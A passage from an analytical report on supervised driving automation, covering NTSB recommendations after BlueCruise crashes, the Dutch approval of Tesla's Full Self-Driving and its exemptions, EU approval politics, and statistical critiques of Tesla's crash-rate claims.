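| Design guidelines | Guidance on combining automation with other safety functions, and maximum speeds based on what each system can handle | Transport department |
| Alcohol | Equipment in all new vehicles that detects impairment and prevents or limits driving | NHTSA |
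| Crash data | Automatic notice of crashes to the carmaker, and a record of alerts and faults | NHTSA |

The distraction recommendations follow closely from the two crashes, but the NTSB gave no limit in seconds for a single look away from the road or for a running total. NHTSA would therefore have to choose between something like Euro NCAP's three seconds and IIHS's ten.

Keeping emergency braking on has little downside, but it probably wouldn't have saved anyone in San Antonio or Philadelphia because it was unlikely to activate in those conditions.

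A lower speed would have been more useful. If the Ford in Philadelphia had kept to the 45 mph limit, it would have had about 39% as much kinetic energy (45² ÷ 72.4²), and the driver and the car would both have had longer to react. Speed limits on automation are also more reliable than any alert because they don't depend on the driver's cooperation. But drivers who find the car too slow can switch the automation off and speed by hand.

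Alcohol detection is the only measure aimed at the Philadelphia driver's impairment. The NTSB first recommended it in 2022 and repeated the recommendation in the letter to NHTSA.

The NTSB asked all three to respond within 90 days, by 13 July, and neither Ford nor NHTSA appears to have done so publicly. Ford mostly defended its existing design to investigators, citing reasons such as the need to avoid false braking. NHTSA was already studying how well driver monitoring prevents distraction.

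The NTSB's earlier recommendations have had mixed results. In the same letters, it closed its 2020 recommendations on monitoring standards as "acceptable action" and replaced them with the new ones. It closed three from 2017, about recording what the automation was doing in a crash, as "unacceptable action".

### The Dutch approval and its five exemptions

In Europe, by contrast, a carmaker needs approval before it sells a system. Full Self-Driving breaks several rules in Regulation 171, so Tesla needed exemptions. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law allows exemptions for new technology if the carmaker shows that the technology is at least as safe. RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) notes that Ford already held an Article 39 approval for BlueCruise.

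Tesla asked for five exemptions, each with its own evidence:

| What the car may do | Tesla's main evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel, while the camera can see the driver | 99% fewer minor collisions in lane changes than in Teslas driven by hand |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions, over 214 million lane changes |
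| Start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver for inattention | Only 2.5% of lane changes came within seven seconds of a warning |
| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55–75% fewer hard-cornering events than in manual driving |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | In 98% of high-speed cases, it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it |

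The third exemption matters most for supervision, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Few lane changes follow a warning, which shows that the situation is rare but not that the car is safe when it changes lanes beside a motorcycle while the car's driver is looking at a phone. To show that, Tesla would have to compare collision rates between the roughly 13 million lane changes that followed a warning and the rest, and it presumably has the data to do so.

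There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because a car that abandons a lane change whenever its driver glances down might hesitate in awkward places or miss its exit. But this is a much stronger reason to let the car finish a lane change than to let it start one.

The 2.5% figure also comes from North America, where Tesla uses a different monitoring system. RDW says the European software "differs substantially" from the American version, so success with one is only indirect evidence that the other works.

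Tesla's engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the software. By the rule used for clean drives, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 264,000 miles. Trained drivers were also ready to prevent collisions. On fixed routes in six cities, the car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests. Tesla counted none of the roughly 77 failures as critical to safety.

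The evidence for speeding is narrow because it only compares a car's speed with that of other traffic. Matching the traffic may well be safer on a busy motorway than holding everyone up, but a faster car puts a pedestrian on a quiet street in more danger, however fast the other cars are going.

### Objections to the approval

Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW its own published safety statistics. The agency consulted 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom criticised the figures, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

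RDW says it didn't rely on those statistics. It compared Tesla's European test cars with the newest Teslas without the system, and its own data experts checked the analysis. RDW also spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. This is a good answer to the charge that it took Tesla's word, but others can't check the conclusion because RDW treats much of the file as commercially sensitive.

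RDW has continued to monitor the system since, and made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system, or about 600 kilometres per car, "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define "relevant". Drivers in the Google trial took a few weeks to stop paying attention, so these owners may not have used the system long enough to do the same.

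Besides objecting to the data, ETSC told RDW in a letter that the system appeared to go beyond even the next, looser version of Regulation 171. In June, it told ministers in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance functions that EU law already requires. It also argued in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. This seems to be one of its best points, since US federal investigators exposed the weaknesses in Ford's monitoring because they had the authority and patience to reconstruct two crashes second by second.

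National governments have mostly complained about speed. Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla stopped drivers from setting it to exceed the speed limit. France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused it in July because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if the surrounding traffic did, but in September he allowed the French testing body UTAC to evaluate two Teslas on the road.

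### Tighter speed and attention rules

Tesla's first concession was on speed. UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that the system could originally exceed the recognised limit by up to 50%, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The 44 km/h that Johanna.be measured in Brussels is just under that. An update cut the margin to 10% and made it reset to zero each time the car starts.

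In the earlier example of a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, a car travelling at 45 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h, while one travelling at 33 km/h hits at about 17 km/h. This 12 km/h difference in initial speed makes a late reaction far less harmful, even though the driver is no more attentive.

In November, RDW approved stricter monitoring for cars with Tesla's newer computer. According to IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, warnings now come earlier, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and inattention during a manoeuvre counts as a full strike towards losing the system. The strike partly addresses the concern about the third exemption, but it penalises the driver afterwards, and the car may still start the manoeuvre.

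Neither RDW nor Tesla has published evidence that the new alerts make drivers more attentive. RDW tested the update on its track and on public roads and found no unintended consequences, but those tests can't show what owners will learn to get away with over three months.

Tesla is tightening its driver monitoring in Europe while relaxing it in the US. If the stricter alerts work, European drivers should look away less than US drivers and step in sooner when the car makes a mistake. The software and roads also differ between the two regions, so comparing European owners before and after the November update would be a better test. RDW's monthly reports may already contain the necessary data.

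Italy's permit, which runs to April 2029, requires drivers to keep both hands on the wheel at all times, according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026). Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel. But Tesla's exemption lets the car skip its hands-on requests, so Italian cars won't enforce Italy's rule unless they get different software.

### What a name leads drivers to expect

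Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October, Moon (2026) reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*. Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, according to UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system*. The new name has to appear on the car's screen, in the manual and in advertisements. In April, RDW's head of type approval, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, had said that the software was driver assistance "despite its name", as Reuters paraphrased him in *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

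California law prohibits names that would lead a reasonable buyer to think a partially automated car drives itself. In December 2025, the state's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had been deceptive.

A system's name affects what drivers expect of it. In 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, giving only their names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with no more than about a third for any other name.

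However, owners judge a system by their experience with it as well as by its name. In a later IIHS survey of regular users, 53% of Super Cruise drivers said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, against 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The name "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", but the system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A cautious name is useful mainly for new owners and people who borrow the car, and will probably have little effect on someone whose Tesla has driven them to work without a mistake for six months.

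### Twelve approvals and a postponed vote

Other EU countries can recognise the Dutch approval on their own territory. Lithuania and Estonia did so first, followed by Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland. On 20 November, Italy became the twelfth country, counting the Netherlands.

EU-wide approval needs a vote by the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the population, must be in favour. The committee discussed the application in June without voting. Tesla had suggested that a vote might come on 6 October, but that day's agenda allowed only 25 minutes of further discussion. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting, when the committee may vote, has moved from 1 to 15 December.

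Twelve countries have approved Tesla's system, but they have about 129 million people, or 29% of the EU's population, well short of the threshold of about 292 million. Adding Germany and France would still leave the total slightly short. A country that allows the system at home may also hesitate to impose it on its neighbours.

Germany may be becoming more supportive of assisted driving. Dagens PS's *Rattlöst i Rom* quotes the German transport minister as saying in October that he wanted Tesla drivers throughout the EU to benefit from it as soon as possible.

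ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that if the committee votes to authorise Tesla's exemptions, the European Commission must propose changing Regulation 171 to match. Other carmakers could then ask for the same exemptions, including permission for a car to start a manoeuvre just after warning an inattentive driver, even if RDW has never tested their monitoring systems.

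## Whether supervised automation reduces crashes

The ideal test of whether partial automation prevents crashes would compare the same drivers in the same cars, on the same roads and in the same weather, with and without the automation. None of the evidence below meets that standard, though some comes much closer than the rest.

### An experiment Tesla could run

Tesla could estimate whether Full Self-Driving reduces crashes by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of owners and comparing crashes per mile between the two halves. Random assignment would balance the drivers' ages, roads and weather. The comparison would have to include all driving in both halves, whether or not the system was on. Otherwise, owners who switched it off before a snowstorm would make it look safer than it is.

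A Tesla driven by hand has roughly one crash that sets off an airbag every two million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a trial would need about 1,400 of these crashes in each group. That would take 2.8 billion miles per group, or about 235,000 cars driving 12,000 miles each for a year. If the system halved crashes, about 8,000 cars in each group would be enough. No university could run the larger trial, but Tesla says it has more than three million cars on US roads.

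### Tesla's claim of nine times fewer collisions

Tesla instead compares miles driven with the system on to miles driven without it. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports the figures Tesla was publishing in late October 2026, which cover twelve months in North America. With the system on, Teslas drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 "major" collisions, defined as those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. In a "minor" collision, no restraint fires, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

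| Driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving | 6.01 million | 1.76 million |
| Tesla by hand, with active safety features | 2.03 million | 0.69 million |
| Tesla by hand, without those features | 0.85 million | 0.29 million (estimate) |
| US average (Tesla's estimate) | 0.66 million | 0.23 million (estimate) |

Tesla advertises that cars using Full Self-Driving have one-ninth as many major collisions as the US average. Teslas driven by hand, with emergency braking and similar features, already have about one-third as many, so Full Self-Driving can account for at most the remaining factor of three.

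Much of the gap between hand-driven Teslas and the average car probably comes from the cars' age. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and many cars of that age have no automatic emergency braking. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.4 times as far between major collisions as those without, although their owners may also differ. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman calls an earlier edition of Tesla's report "marketing puffery", partly because it uses the average car as a baseline.

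The US average also counts different crashes. Tesla divides the miles driven by all US vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car had to be towed. A car can need towing even if its airbags didn't deploy, and a car that drives away from such a crash still counts. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal say in a letter that Tesla could have used federal data on airbag deployments instead (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If airbags had deployed in half of the vehicles in the towing data (an invented figure), the ninefold advantage would shrink to four and a half.

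The average for minor collisions is even less reliable. Tesla estimated it by multiplying its national estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. Its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions therefore doesn't use any count of minor collisions in other makers' cars. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the average. It describes the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct one, and that comparison deserves more attention than the advertised figure.

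### Goodall's correction for 2018 to 2021

Drivers use automation more on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, calculated how much this had made Autopilot appear safer. The result is dated because it uses Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, but the method is still useful.

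In those reports, Teslas on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features. A separate study of Tesla owners found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as motorways, compared with 30% of miles driven by hand. In a large American study that recorded ordinary drivers from 2012 to 2014, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the motorway as on it. If a motorway mile has a risk of 1, the average risk of the roads in each group was

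- on Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07
- by hand: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

Even if Autopilot had made no difference to safety, its crash rate would have been 37% lower because of where people used it (1.07 ÷ 1.71 = 0.63). Tesla's ratio was 0.57, which is 43% lower. Adjusting for where people used Autopilot reduces that advantage to about 9% (0.57 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.91). Goodall's own calculation puts it at 10%.

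The answer depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio. The American study found slightly more airbag crashes per mile on motorways than elsewhere. With that ratio, Autopilot would keep its whole advantage, but the study's drivers had only about nine airbag crashes. In Tesla's 2025 data, airbag crashes in manually driven cars are 3.5 times as frequent off the motorway as on it. With that ratio, Autopilot would be about a third worse than manual driving. Both substitutions mix different years and road definitions, so neither gives a better estimate than Goodall's, but together they show how little anyone could conclude from Tesla's early reports.

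Goodall also corrected for drivers' ages, using a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners. If the owners had the same mix of ages as American drivers in general, Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11% higher. This correction affects comparisons with the general public. It matters less for comparisons between groups of Tesla owners, unless automation use varies with age.

In January 2023, Tesla revised its past safety reports and merged manual driving with and without active safety features into one category, according to *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024). For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla had originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them. The merged rate was 101.6, which would mean that almost all manual driving was done without the features, even though emergency braking turns on automatically at the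 start of every drive. Autopilot's advantage that quarter was about twofold over manual driving with the features and nearly fivefold over the merged category. Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had left out some data or classified it in an unexplained way.

### The same correction with 2025 data

Tesla's dossier for European regulators is much better than those early reports because it gives collisions and miles driven for each type of road. The table covers major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The last column is the incidence rate ratio, which is the collision rate with Full Self-Driving divided by the rate for manual driving with active safety features.

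| Road | Collisions with FSD | FSD miles (millions) | FSD rate per million miles | Rate by hand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector (busier town street) | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access (residential street) | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads together | 382 | 1,912 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

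The combined data for all road types suggest that Full Self-Driving reduces major collisions by 61%. This figure doesn't account for differences in where the cars were driven. At the hand-driven rate for each type of road, the cars would have had about 752 major collisions over the miles that Full Self-Driving covered. They had 382, which is 49% fewer. Most of the reduction therefore remains after correcting for road type, unlike Autopilot's. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of crash rates is below 1 on every type of road.

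The remaining 49% may still not be due to the software. Tesla could not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and owners decide when to switch the system on. Suppose that 10% of the miles on some type of road are difficult, because of snow or roadworks for instance, and that crashes are ten times as frequent there. If owners always drive those miles by hand, the hand-driven rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the rate on easy miles. Full Self-Driving would then appear to cut crashes by 47% without making anyone safer. If owners used it half as much in difficult conditions, it would appear to cut them by 24%. Selection can also make the system look worse than it is, since a driver who is tired or has been drinking may be more inclined to let the car drive.

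Driving conditions can affect crash rates as much as Tesla says Full Self-Driving does. In Tesla's data, people driving manually have 45% fewer major collisions per mile on European motorways than on North American ones. Tesla reports the same reduction for Full Self-Driving on North American motorways.

The cars in the two groups also differ. All those in the Full Self-Driving group have Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, while the hand-driven group is defined more broadly as Teslas with active safety features. Tesla matched the cars in a separate study of lane changes, where both groups had the newer computer and owners who had enabled the system. On motorways, it counted 8 minor collisions in 163 million automated lane changes and 528 in 106 million by hand, so the automated rate was about 1% of the manual rate.

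A 99% reduction is hard to take at face value when the reduction in minor collisions for all motorway driving is 52%. The system may be exceptionally good at changing lanes. But a driver who sees an automated lane change going wrong will take the wheel, and if the car then records the manoeuvre as manual, the figures for automated lane changes will leave out the most dangerous ones. Tesla could check this by publishing the collisions that followed an abandoned lane change.

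The trend over time is better evidence for Tesla. On urban collector roads, the crash rate with Full Self-Driving fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manual driving hardly changed. Owners drove more than four times as far with the system in 2025 and used it for a larger share of their town driving, so they were probably less selective about when to switch it on, which should have raised the crash rate. Better software is a plausible explanation for the drop, though the owners who started using the system in 2025 may also have been safer drivers.

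More town driving can raise the overall crash rate even if the software stays the same. The pseudonymous newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the share of Full Self-Driving miles off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% in a year. At the 2025 rates, that change alone would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7%. Motorhead argues from recent federal crash reports that the system is deteriorating, but total crash counts can't show that without an adjustment for the change in roads.

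### Pedestrians, late takeovers and lost data

Tesla's definitions suit crashes between cars better than the crashes this kind of automation might cause with pedestrians. A two-tonne car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact. If it hits a motorcycle and rider with a combined weight of 300 kg from behind, at a closing speed of 50 km/h, it loses about 6.5 km/h. Both losses are below the 8 km/h threshold for a minor collision, and neither impact necessarily sets off an airbag, so a pedestrian's death could be missing from both columns. Tesla notes that federal records of fatal crashes include "certain non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types".

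This gap also affects driving by hand, so it doesn't necessarily favour the automation. But it makes a 49% reduction in major collisions very weak evidence on whether Full Self-Driving hits fewer pedestrians or motorcyclists. To answer that, Tesla would need to find those crashes in police or hospital records and sort them by whether Full Self-Driving was in use.

Drivers also switch the system off just before some crashes. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on within five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The senators object that five seconds can leave out crashes in which the automation created the danger and the driver then took over. Five seconds should cover most crashes in which a driver tries and fails to correct a sudden error, since drivers usually react faster than that. A 30-second window will include some crashes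 that a driver caused after leaving the motorway and taking over normally.

The choice of window is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If a longer window moved 38 collisions from the hand-driven group to the Full Self-Driving group, increasing the Full Self-Driving total by a tenth, the reduction after the road correction would fall from 49% to 44%. The reduction would disappear only if Tesla had missed about 350 Full Self-Driving collisions, nearly as many as it counted. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the rates with both windows.

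Some severe crashes may never reach Tesla's records because they destroy the equipment that sends the data. This should affect automated and manual driving about equally, so it biases the comparison with national figures more than the comparison within Tesla's fleet. However, in NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility (EA26002), Tesla admitted that it could not identify one kind of crash consistently, so even its internal counts may be incomplete.

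### The first European results

Tesla has also begun to publish results from European customers. EVwire reports no motorway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres driven with the system between 10 April and 26 July 2026, against 88 in 429.3 million kilometres driven by hand. According to zecar, the comparison covers the same countries, starting from the date each country approved the system, and the people driving by hand had active safety features on.

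The cars on Full Self-Driving would have had about 8.6 collisions at the hand-driven rate. They had none, and the chance of that happening by luck is about one in 5,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. By the 3/n rule for records with no collisions, the true rate with the system on could still be as high as about a third of the hand-driven rate.

These figures leave open the same question about when owners choose to use the system. They also come from its first summer in Europe. According to EVwire, the data for 10 April to 24 August covered about 70,000 users, and none of them had used the approved system for more than four and a half months. Results for the same owners through their first and second winters would be much more informative than another summer of data from new owners.

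### What insurers can measure

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works alongside IIHS, can compare insurance claims for cars that have a feature with claims for similar cars that don't. IIHS does much the same with police reports. Both methods count every crash, whether or not the feature was on at the time, so they avoid the problem that drivers choose when to engage it.

Comparing crash rates in cars with and without a feature works well for automatic emergency braking because drivers leave it on. Goodall cites a 2016 Highway Loss Data Institute study that checked cars arriving for service and found 93% of 659 front crash prevention systems switched on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with emergency braking and collision warning had half the rate of rear-end crashes, but it did not find lower crash rates in cars with partial automation.

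The finding on partial automation is stronger evidence against a large benefit across all driving than against a moderate benefit while the system is on. Suppose a driver uses partial automation for a quarter of their miles, all on motorways. At Tesla's crash rates for manual driving, those miles would account for only about 10% of the driver's major collisions. A system that halved those collisions would cut the total by about 5%, a reduction that differences between people who buy the option and people who don't could easily hide. Someone who uses Full Self-Driving from their driveway to the office uses it for far more of their driving, so findings about motorway systems can't settle whether Tesla's system reduces crashes.

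Counting all crashes is also the only way to find out whether partial automation makes people worse drivers when it is off. Kyle Shanahan, the football coach, crashed when he wrongly thought his automation was on. Any rule based on whether the system was engaged would count his crash as manual driving, but an insurer would count it against the car in which he had learned to rely on automation.

### Why incident reports cannot rank carmakers

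NHTSA's reporting rule, the Standing General Order of 2021, applies only to serious crashes that the carmaker knows about. The NTSB counted 2,439 reports from Tesla under the rule, about 85% of the total, but this doesn't mean that Teslas have 85% of the crashes.

Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically. Ford's telematics did not send direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment, and Ford learned of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes late and from other sources. Suppose two carmakers with equally safe cars each have 1,000 reportable crashes. If one learns of 95% of them and the other of 10%, the first files 950 reports and the second files 100. The reporting rule therefore gives the company with better information a worse public record.

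The reports also don't include mileage. Tesla reported 207 crashes for May 2026, a monthly record at the time. Loupia (2026), in *Tesla recense 207 accidents avec l'Autopilot ou le FSD*, points out that the fleet is growing and that Tesla publishes no verifiable mileage. July's count was 236, including four fatal crashes, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*. If Tesla owners drove twice as far with the automation as a year earlier, twice as many reports would mean no change in safety. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report miles and road types. NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

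Crash reports are less useful when the public can't read what happened. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* says that Tesla has redacted the description in 99.9% of its 3,763 reports as confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. Outsiders therefore can't separate Autopilot crashes from those on Full Self-Driving, or find out which version of the software was running.

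Journalists can sometimes find details missing from a filing by matching it to local news, as Electrek did with the motorcycle crash in Moraine. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further cases from a similar investigation. But this method only finds crashes that made the news, which are mostly fatal, and it doesn't reveal what the car detected. Some of Tesla's software details may be commercially sensitive, but it is much harder to see why a sentence saying that the car hit a stopped lorry at night would be.

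### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo offers the best test of whether a car can do without a supervising driver. Boshouwers writes in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Waymo's cars had driven about 125 million miles with no human safety monitor by early 2026, and that the company reported lower collision rates than human drivers. This supports the third view's claim that engineers can build a car to handle its own failures, at least where Waymo operates.

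Comparing Waymo's driverless cars with Tesla's supervised ones doesn't show that a supervised car is more dangerous. Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they run as a taxi fleet in areas the company selects, while a Tesla owner can use Full Self-Driving on an unfamiliar road in the rain. To isolate the supervisor's effect, someone would have to run the same software on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Deaths are also too rare to compare yet, since ordinary driving would produce only one or two in 125 million miles.

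To find a fair human baseline, Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) used police reports and mileage from four US states to estimate human crash rates separately for motorways and surface streets, by severity and type of crash. Benchmarks like these would be a far better comparison for Tesla's mileage than a national average based on towed cars. Tesla would still need to count the same crashes that the police do, including those with pedestrians that set off no airbag.
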